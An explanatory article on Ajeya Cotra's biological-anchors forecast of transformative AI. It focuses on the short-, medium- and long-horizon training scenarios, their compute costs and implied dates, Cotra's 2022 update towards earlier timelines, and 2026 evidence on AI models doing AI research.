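# Short-, medium- and long-horizon training in forecasts of transformative AI

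## How the biological anchors forecast works

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report on when such AI might arrive, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI, among other things. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. The least certain input is the training horizon, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. Cotra calls this the "effective horizon length".

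Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1990s. By Cotra's account, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the brain, followed the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once a brain-sized computer cost $1,000 or $10,000, which they put between 2010 and 2030. But a computer able to run a mind also needs the right program, and the older forecasts underestimated the cost of finding it, which in machine learning is the cost of training. Cotra told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that her report added a thorough public estimate of that cost. She released the work to collect comments, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux".

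### The question and its two halves

Cotra tried to estimate the year in which a single project could afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning one model that would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it went to work. She measures that effect by economic growth. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. Her estimate is a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive, and she told Filan that it could be too late or too early. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, while a shortage of data or suitable training environments could delay developers after the computation had become affordable.

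Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a visual guide in 2022 that divides the report into two parts. The first, the training requirement, is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and network designs. The second, affordability, is the number of FLOP a project could buy in each later year.

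Whether a training run is affordable in a given year depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The forecast date is the year in which this spending becomes enough to buy the required computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

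Nobody had trained a transformative model or anything close to one, so Cotra had no trend to extend for the training requirement. She used biology to estimate it instead.

### The six anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate of the training requirement based on a quantity in nature. Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and reasoned from the computation that went into producing a brain. That amount depends heavily on what one counts, and her lowest and highest counts differ by seventeen orders of magnitude.

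The lifetime anchor is based on the computation that one human brain performs while a person grows up. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. That comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more data than a person takes in.

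The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. It assumes that engineers would have to repeat the whole evolutionary search that produced the brain.

The genome anchor falls between those two. Its model has a processing rate close to the brain's but only about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes. Each training sample lasts years, comparable to a generation in evolution.

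The other three are the neural network anchors, and Cotra gave them most of the weight in the forecast. She imagined a model about ten times the size of the brain, built like existing neural networks, and estimated the compute needed to train it from how data needs grow with model size. The three anchors differ only in their training horizon. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (a unit that the next part explains), the medium from 1,000 to a million (about twelve days), and the long from a million to a billion (about 32 years).

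### The training formula

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a huge number of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations. Training usually begins with random parameters. The training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on some data, scores the output, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

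Developers of language models start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, for instance in a game, and the algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward.

The computation needed for training is the computation per unit of experience times the amount of experience. Cotra measured experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. A model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain, but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words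 per second, uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person.

F stands for FLOP per subjective second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for the brain. She divided the brain estimate by ten because a transformative model need not match people at everything, then multiplied by about a hundred because human engineering tends to do worse than nature. Her example is the camera, which is still worse than the eye in resolution, size and cost.

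The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, P. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From these ranges she chose roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing F by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

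Bigger networks need more data, and Cotra wrote the number of data points as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters. K sets the general level and α sets how quickly the need grows with size. From theory and experiments on existing models, she estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. Because α is below 1, data grows more slowly than the model, so ten times the parameters require about six times the data points. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

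One quantity is still missing, because a data point can be a glance at one word or a whole game of chess. The horizon H is the number of subjective seconds in each data point. So:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

In units, this is FLOP per subjective second, times subjective seconds per data point, times data points.

Cotra gave the example of a developer who wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, which takes hours of play, and who sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size might manage it, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula then yields about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (The draft prints 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the total matches 3 × 10⁹.) If one second of play were enough to judge the model,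 the same network would cost around $60,000 to train.

### The training horizon

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reproduces Cotra's exact definition of effective horizon length: "how much data the model must process (on average) to tell", at some chosen confidence, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". A perturbation is a small change to the model's parameters. Training consists of a great many such changes, and the horizon measures how much data it takes to judge one of them.

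Several things lengthen the horizon. An action's consequences may take a long time to play out. Feedback may be sparse, as when a model playing StarCraft gets feedback only when a ten-minute game ends in a win or a loss. If developers use a quicker substitute score in place of the true result, the substitute may be noisy or biased, and detecting the same improvement then takes more data. Chance also increases the data needed, since a better card player still loses many hands. Some situations are rare but very important, such as a child running into the road in front of a driverless car, so a model goes through a lot of uneventful data before encountering one. Cotra expected longer horizons in reinforcement learning than in prediction tasks, with wide variation within each.

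Next-token prediction has the shortest horizon, a single token or a fraction of a subjective second, because the true token follows each guess immediately. Balancing a pole on one's hand also gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the difference between these last two horizons at up to eight orders of magnitude. If the formula holds and the model stays the same size, learning to run a company directly would take up to a hundred million times as much computation as learning to balance the pole.

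In the interview with Filan, Cotra distinguished noise from delay, which the written definition combines. If a coin flip decides whether an image-recognition model is given the right answer for each photograph, the model will need more photographs, but it can process them in parallel because no guess depends on an earlier one. Making a pot of coffee involves little noise, but the steps must be done in order before the result can be judged. Cotra was willing to assume that the tasks she had extrapolated from already included ordinary noise. She would not assume the same for delay, because delays were growing. In 2015, agents for Atari games took account of about the next seven seconds, and by 2020, agents for the far more complex games StarCraft and Dota were looking minutes ahead. In practice, therefore, H mostly represents delay.

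The horizon is called "effective" because most tasks mix skills with different feedback delays. Cotra's toy example is a simulated body with many joints that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but each attempt gives quick feedback. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the lesson is very simple. If learning to move takes N data points of one step each and learning the direction takes M data points of 10,000 steps each, the effective horizon is the average, (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M). If N is a million and M is a hundred, the effective horizon is about two steps.

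However, the average is sensitive to the mix of timescales. Cotra also tried a series of timescales from one to one billion subjective seconds. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2.

The training horizon can therefore be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota agent learned to play well with a training horizon of about two minutes. The training horizon also differs from the task horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to track progress. The task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a finished model can complete at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, which bases its own forecasts on task horizons, notes that Cotra defines horizon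 differently.

Readers of the draft had trouble with the definition. One objected that "how much data" suggests a unit of information, but Cotra gives the horizon in subjective seconds, and the formula uses subjective seconds per sample. The same reader could not see why a test of small changes to a model should set a multiplier for the compute needed to train it.

H should be read as time per data point, because only then do the units cancel to leave FLOP. The subjective second converts between data and time, since it is a quantity of data (three or four words, for a reader) expressed as a length of time. A data point is then a stretch of experience long enough to give one useful piece of feedback on the model, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train P parameters. The conversion is reasonable for text but shakier for data that people never take in at a natural pace, such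 as tables of measurements. The formula also makes the disputed assumption that total data grows in direct proportion to H.

Cotra told Filan that the brain's processing rate mattered most to the forecast, because it enters every anchor, and that the horizon came second. Within the neural network anchors, she called the horizon "my biggest source of uncertainty" and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky reported that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Much of the dispute is about whether hard tasks can be broken into easy ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence for a half-finished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on a million attempts at complete essays. If scientific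 research can be broken down in the same way, the formula should use a small value of H, and if it can't, the value could be millions of times larger.

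## The three training-horizon scenarios in compute and in years

Cotra could not tell how far hard tasks break down into easy ones, so she divided the possible values of H into a short, a medium and a long scenario. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model in each scenario and gave each a probability. The resulting dates for transformative AI are decades apart.

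### Ranges, costs and weights

Each scenario spans a factor of a thousand. Cotra treated every order of magnitude within a scenario as equally likely, so the midpoint of the short scenario, which runs from one second to 17 minutes, is 32 seconds. She chose the boundaries "somewhat arbitrarily", but had reasons for the lowest and highest. One second is close to the shortest horizons in the machine learning of 2020. Thirty-two years is longer than early humans took to grow up and have children, and so exceeds the usual horizon in human evolution.

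| Scenario | Range in subjective seconds | In everyday time | Midpoint | Median training cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

(The draft prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range. That must be a slip, because a midpoint of one year requires a lower end of about 12 days.)

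Cotra gives examples of work in each range. A model that answers customer service calls would have a short horizon, since most calls last a few minutes and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Studying a new company and deciding whether to invest, as a venture capitalist does, would have a medium horizon, with episodes of hours or days. For the long horizon, she imagined a population of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes of several subjective years.

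Long-horizon training would only be practical with very fast models. At human speed, a single data point at the midpoint of the long scenario would take a year. At a thousand times human speed, it would take about nine hours. Cotra expected that developers would have to run the network thousands of times per second to finish training in a reasonable time.

Nobody could have paid for any of the three in 2020. At the price Cotra used for that year, about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the median cost of the short scenario was $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in a year.

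Cotra set the weights partly by working down from the anchor that requires the most computation. She thought it 90% likely that training a transformative model would take at most the computation in the evolution anchor, and 80% likely that it would take at most that in the long scenario. Of that 80%, she gave 35% to the three anchors that require the least computation, with 5% for the lifetime anchor, 20% for the short scenario and 10% for the genome anchor. The remaining 45% went to the medium and long scenarios. She gave the medium scenario the larger share because her default guess for the hardest skills was a horizon of many months. She found it easier to believe that researchers could shorten this by two or three orders of magnitude, to the medium range, than by five or six, to the short range.

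Cotra gave 10% of the weight to the evolution anchor, which has a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even this much compute would not be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The lifetime anchor has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP. The genome anchor's median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about a tenth of the medium scenario's.

Cotra made one further adjustment before combining the anchors. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, without producing anything transformative. She therefore ruled out compute requirements below that level and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if it took so little compute. The adjustment removed about 10% of the short scenario's probability and barely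 changed the medium and long scenarios.

### Checking the costs against the formula

The published medians can be compared with the training formula from the previous section. With F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, each subjective second of horizon adds 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to the cost of training. Multiplying by the three midpoints gives:

- short: 32 seconds × 6.5 × 10³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP
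- medium: 31,600 seconds × 6.5 × 10³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP
- long: 31.6 million seconds × 6.5 × 10³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

These results are higher than Cotra's medians by a factor of 20 in the short scenario, 7 in the medium and 2 in the long. The gap should be about the same in all three, because only H changes between them. The midpoint of H rises by a factor of 1,000 from each scenario to the next, so the median should rise by about as much, but Cotra's medians rise by a factor of more than 3,000.

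Epoch AI's guide gives different medians for the short scenario (10³² FLOP) and the long (10³⁷), but the same 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium, so adjacent medians are only about three hundredfold apart. It also swaps the weights of the short and long scenarios, giving the short 15% and the long 20%. The draft may have changed between readings. Rohin Shah, who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, warned that his numbers might already be out of date.

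Rounding is a more likely explanation for the medians. Suppose the true values were close to 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, each a thousand times the one before. On a logarithmic scale, 3 × 10³¹ is about halfway between 10³¹ and 10³², so one writer could round it down and another up. The same goes for the long scenario. Cotra's forecast fits this explanation, because she expected algorithmic progress to cut the short scenario's compute a hundredfold to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which implies a starting point of 3 × 10³¹.

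On that reading, the formula overshoots by a factor of seven in every scenario, and a small difference in F would account for it. Training compute scales as F^1.8, because a model that performs more operations also has more parameters and needs more data. Reducing F by a factor of three therefore reduces training compute by a factor of about seven. Cotra also gave each input a probability distribution rather than simply multiplying central values, and a factor of seven is small compared with the roughly three orders of magnitude of uncertainty she allowed on either side of the central model size.

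### From compute to years

Counting doublings helps convert a training requirement into a date. The effective computation a developer can afford doubles when the budget doubles, when the price of computation halves, or when better algorithms halve the computation required. Under Cotra's assumptions, spending adds 0.5 doublings per year and falling prices add 0.4. Algorithms add another 0.5 in the medium and long scenarios, where the computation required halves every two years, and about 0.33 in the short scenario, where it halves every three years.

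A horizon that is a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). While all three trends continue, developers gain 1.4 doublings a year and need about 7 years to gain all ten. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP and can grow only as fast as the economy, falling prices and better algorithms provide 0.9 doublings a year, and ten doublings take about 11 years. If algorithms have also stopped improving, the gains come almost entirely from falling prices, and ten doublings take more than 20 years.

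Cotra's forecast assumes that algorithmic progress can cut the compute requirement by a factor of at most 100 in the short-horizon scenario, 1,000 in the medium and 10,000 in the long. Rose Hadshar, in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's reason for setting different limits, which is that there should be less left to save if the requirement is already low.

Cotra chose the halving times by judgement, starting from measurements on image recognition, where the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a model that nobody has trained yet. Savings on image or language models would have to carry over to it, and several separate problems, such as vision and motor control, might all need progress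 before the total computation needed fell. According to the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra had spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

Cotra's starting point for 2025 was that the largest training run would cost $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Projecting the medians forward from there, with algorithmic gains counted from 2020 and the American economy growing at 3% a year, gives roughly the following date for each scenario taken alone.

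| Scenario | Required computation halves every | Limit on algorithmic savings | Median cost becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 years | 100-fold | about 2036 |
| Medium | 2 years | 1,000-fold | about 2044 |
| Long | 2 years | 10,000-fold | about 2063 |

In the short-horizon scenario, five years of improvements in algorithms reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2025. That is about 8,000 times what the largest project could buy, a gap of 13 doublings that takes between ten and eleven years to close.

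In the medium scenario, algorithmic progress reaches its limit of a thousandfold saving in compute around 2040, which leaves a requirement of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Spending reaches its limit of 1% of GDP about two years later. By then a project can buy at least half the compute it needs, and falling prices make the rest affordable by 2044.

The long scenario is still far out of reach when the limits take effect. Its ten-thousandfold saving is complete around 2047, when the requirement has fallen to 10³⁴ FLOP, but a project can then afford less than a hundredth of that. The remaining seven doublings have to come from falling hardware prices and economic growth, which together provide less than half a doubling a year. Moving from the medium to the long scenario therefore adds about 19 years, while moving from the short to the medium adds only 8, although both moves increase the computation required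 by about the same factor.

The dates are rough, and those for the short and long scenarios depend on whose medians one uses. With Epoch AI's figures, the short scenario becomes affordable around 2038 and the long around 2055, while the medium stays at 2044. The long scenario also depends on a forecast of hardware prices several decades ahead, and Cotra trusted her price forecast only until about 2040. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she called the forecast beyond that point "substantially more murky and likely incorrect".

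Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* estimates the size of the largest training run without allowing for better algorithms, so it offers a partial check on the dates above. Its central estimates are 10^32.4 FLOP in 2040, 10^35.3 in 2050 and 10^38.1 in 2060. They pass Cotra's short median during the 2030s, her medium median during the 2040s and her long median at about 2060, which is close to those dates. But the estimates are very uncertain, with a range for 2050 of 10^31.8 to 10^38.9 FLOP. At the low end, a developer could barely afford the short scenario that year, while at the high end it could afford the long one.

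Growth since 2020 has been faster than Cotra assumed, as Astral Codex Ten found, and faster growth shortens every one of these intervals.

### The combined forecast

For each year and anchor, Cotra estimated the chance that a project could afford the required computation. She then took a weighted average across the anchors to get one probability for each year.

Epoch AI's guide reports the probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, reaching 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra gave her median as 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting too much precision. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

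The median forecast depends heavily on the medium scenario. The three anchors that require less compute (the lifetime anchor, the short scenario and the genome anchor) together hold 35% of the probability, and the medium scenario brings the total to 65%. If each anchor required a single fixed amount of compute, the forecast would pass 50% when the medium scenario became affordable. The forecast instead uses a full distribution for each anchor, which moves the median later, to 2052. Much of the probability in each anchor lies above its median compute requirement, and developers take a long time to afford the extra compute once spending and algorithms have reached their limits.

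The forecast stays well below 100% in 2100 for similar reasons. Cotra puts a tenth of the probability on compute requirements above all the anchors, and the evolution anchor is barely affordable by then. Even after she assumes that better algorithms cut its requirement 100,000-fold, its median is 10³⁶ FLOP, close to what 1% of American GDP would buy in 2100, long after computation reaches its lowest price.

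The median forecast would fall in the mid-2030s if the short-horizon scenario were certain, and in the late 2050s or early 2060s if the long-horizon scenario were. Epoch AI's guide moves five percentage points of probability from the short scenario to the long, which affects the forecast much less.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the output was too high for the near future, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could hold up a project that had enough computation. She thought it was too low for the more distant future, because researchers would probably have found ways to build transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

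She also made conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. The conservative median is 2090. The chances by 2100 are closer together, at 60%, 80% and 90% respectively.

Assumptions about affordability can move the dates as much as the horizon does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including 80 superforecasters with strong records of prediction, made forecasts about prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left the anchors and their weights alone. This lowered the model's probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run to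 cost only $35 million by the end of 2024, and spending to double about every eight years after that. Hadshar points out that by 2023 new estimates from Epoch AI had already shown some of the tournament's forecasts to be wrong, so this is weak evidence for later dates. It does show that the same 8.8-hour horizon can give a date in the 2040s or at the end of the century, depending on the affordability assumptions.

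### Why the horizon was the largest uncertainty

Cotra had some evidence for every term in the formula except H. She could draw on neuroscience for a processing rate and on experiments with existing networks for how data needs grow with size. H depends on the problem that developers will eventually use to train a transformative model, which nobody had designed yet. As Epoch AI notes, there was nothing from which to extrapolate or calculate H.

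An error in F could change the training compute as much as an error in H, because F enters the formula almost squared. But Cotra had a central estimate for F and only a very wide range for H. Since the formula multiplies by H, the estimate of training compute varies by the same factor as H.

H is an average over all of a model's training, so knowing which skills a transformative model needs would not be enough to determine it. Some of the researchers Cotra spoke to thought that learning to predict would take nearly all the training compute. They thought a model that learns to predict what comes next builds concepts it can use almost anywhere, and then needs very little extra training for each skill. The average horizon would then stay short even if some of those skills take months to exercise.

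Another view is that a significant share of the training must consist of long tasks, especially learning a complicated new skill over months or years. Even a small share would dominate the average task length. Suppose 1% of the data points last 10⁸ subjective seconds each, or about three years. The average is then at least 10⁶ seconds, or 12 days, however short the other 99% are, which puts the model at the bottom of the long-horizon scenario. If the share is 10%, the average is at least 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

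Cotra leaned towards this second view when she began her research, but by the end she was very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about the mix explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she had talked to. Experiments could not easily settle the question, because she did not know how to measure what fraction of a network's capacity goes to a particular skill and was not sure the idea made sense.

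The right horizon may also change with time. Cotra expected researchers to find ways of shortening it, for instance by having people reward good intermediate steps before the final result is known. This would take years of practice and new infrastructure, so she considered a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The forecast keeps its weights fixed, but Cotra wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. If researchers moved a problem from the middle of the medium range to the middle of the short one, they would reduce the training compute by a factor of a thousand, as much as Cotra allowed for all algorithmic progress in the medium scenario up to 2100.

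## The view that short-horizon training is enough

By August 2022, Cotra thought short horizons more likely, which was one of the main reasons she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The case for short horizons is that automating AI research may be enough to transform the world, that AI research gives a model plenty of data and quick feedback, that long projects break down into shorter ones, and that a pretrained model may need comparatively little reinforcement learning to handle the work that does not.

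Others had reached this view before Cotra. She credited Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, with helping her picture what short-horizon training could look like.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

In 2020 Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a person can do in a remote job, especially scientific research. Many copies of it would then speed up science as a whole. In 2022 she described a shorter route, in which a model that can do most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering speeds up AI development, which soon produces models that can do the rest of science. For example, if developers would otherwise need ten more years to build a model that can do science, a model that made their field progress ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

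The lower bar of automating only AI research reduces two inputs to the training formula. The model can be smaller because it automates one field instead of all of them, and the horizon can be shorter because AI research has some unusual advantages as a subject for training.

One advantage is that developers can train on public code, their companies' private code, records of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises that slightly smaller models generate. Cotra also thought that finished code contains most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and experiment that produced it. The other advantage is that a program can try many small changes to a network's design or training algorithm and measure the effect of each, so she expected brute-force search to achieve more in machine learning than in other sciences.

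One reader replied that such a search might find only the easy improvements. Small changes to existing algorithms could run out before producing a model capable of general scientific discovery, which might require a new kind of learning algorithm.

### Dropping the learning requirement

Cotra had expected long horizons in 2020 mainly because of meta-learning, which means training a model on many learning problems so that it becomes good at learning new skills. If each problem is to master a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics, a single data point lasts as long as it takes to learn that skill. This had raised her median estimate of the horizon to several subjective hours.

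By 2022 she had seen little evidence that meta-learning took little compute, so that was not why she changed her mind. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, such as translating English sentences into French, but a bilingual person picks up that pattern almost at once, so it is weak evidence about skills that take people weeks to learn. More persuasive evidence would have been a model that trained on various video games and then learned an unfamiliar one in a few hours of play.

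She changed her view of what the first transformative models would need. Models that learn slowly could still speed up AI research if they worked on problems close to their training data. Efficient learners could come later, perhaps with the help of those models. Critics who consider efficient learning indispensable reject this view and still accept the original argument for longer horizons.

### The GPT-N anchor

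The short scenario of 2020 had a midpoint horizon of 32 subjective seconds, but a language model's horizon is about one second. In 2022 Cotra gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N" (named for a future member of OpenAI's GPT series), which represents the computation needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size of the brain. Dividing the short scenario's median by 32 gives between 3 × 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP, depending on how one rounds that median.

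The anchor allows for further training after pretraining. Cotra thought developers would most likely add reinforcement learning that used many orders of magnitude less data. The averaging formula for the effective horizon shows how much less data it would have to use to keep the horizon short. Suppose pretraining takes N data points of one second each, and reinforcement learning takes M episodes of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. When M is N divided by 28,800, the two phases use the same amount of compute and the effective horizon is only about two seconds. For a model that needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points in pretraining, this allows more than 20 billion eight-hour episodes. If reinforcement learning instead needed as many data points as pretraining, the effective horizon would be four hours, well within the medium range.

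The short-horizon view is therefore compatible with some training on long tasks, as long as pretraining teaches most of what a model needs for them and relatively few episodes can teach the rest. The most direct test of this is how much developers have spent on reinforcement learning since 2024, which a later section covers.

### How much of the ten years came from the horizon

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance but did not say how many years each one moved her forecast. The assumptions of her 2020 model allow a rough estimate for two of them.

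Cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one saves five doublings of computation. At the model's rate of about 1.2 doublings a year in the short scenario, training becomes affordable in about 2032 instead of about 2036. The effect on the overall median depends on how much probability she moved from the medium scenario to the shorter ones.

The other is the price of hardware. Cotra raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, through three corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times. Even with the horizon at 8.8 hours, this moves the medium scenario from about 2044 to about 2040. Because the median depends heavily on the medium scenario, the hardware correction could account for several of the ten years, although Cotra put it last on her list.

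Cotra also expected research and investment to reinforce each other, a point she credited to Shulman. In 2020 she had extended the trends in spending, prices and algorithms without modelling their causes. But profitable models would attract more money for chips and research, and models that were not yet transformative could do part of the research. Either effect would make transformative AI arrive sooner, whatever training horizon it required. Two other observations on her list also supported an earlier date for any horizon. Larger models had kept improving, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

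Some evidence pointed to later dates. New results on language models suggested that data needs grow in direct proportion to model size, faster than the 0.8 power she had used, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. Overall, her probability of transformative AI by 2036 still rose from 15% to 35%, and she gave 60% by 2050. She calculated that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

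The lower bar and the smaller learning requirement therefore explain only part of the shift. Someone who rejected both could still have moved the date several years earlier.

### Breaking long projects into shorter ones

If a year-long project is a collection of shorter tasks, a model may never need to train on year-long episodes. Cotra, who now works at METR, developed this argument in early 2026. She concluded that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour programming job divides a little better, though the parts keep affecting one another. Several people can share a month-long job if they work from a written design, and a project that would take one person years almost always has to be divided.

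*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI's role in its own research, gives an example. In April, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is less than two days per fix, so the work would have taken that long mainly because there were so many fixes.

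Cotra suggested that if the argument held completely, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage, others would do the individual tasks, and all would keep detailed records. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a shared understanding of the whole project that written instructions do not capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might take two months.

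Even the optimistic version does not reach the short scenario, because eighty hours is 288,000 seconds, in the upper part of the medium range. Dividing projects can remove the need for episodes of months or years, but something else has to shorten the remaining episodes, such as feedback on intermediate steps or skills the model already has from pretraining.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Models now do much of the daily work of AI research, so we can check whether the lower bar is realistic. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thinks this estimate is somewhat too high.

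Claude is strongest where a person has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

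Evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad decision and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only bad decisions by researchers, the results show that models improved, but not that their judgement is better than researchers'.

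Agents still need more help as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

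EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

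Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported for the Associated Press that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from none in February, by the company's own measure. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision. None of the work was fully autonomous. In early 2026, Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year at 10%.

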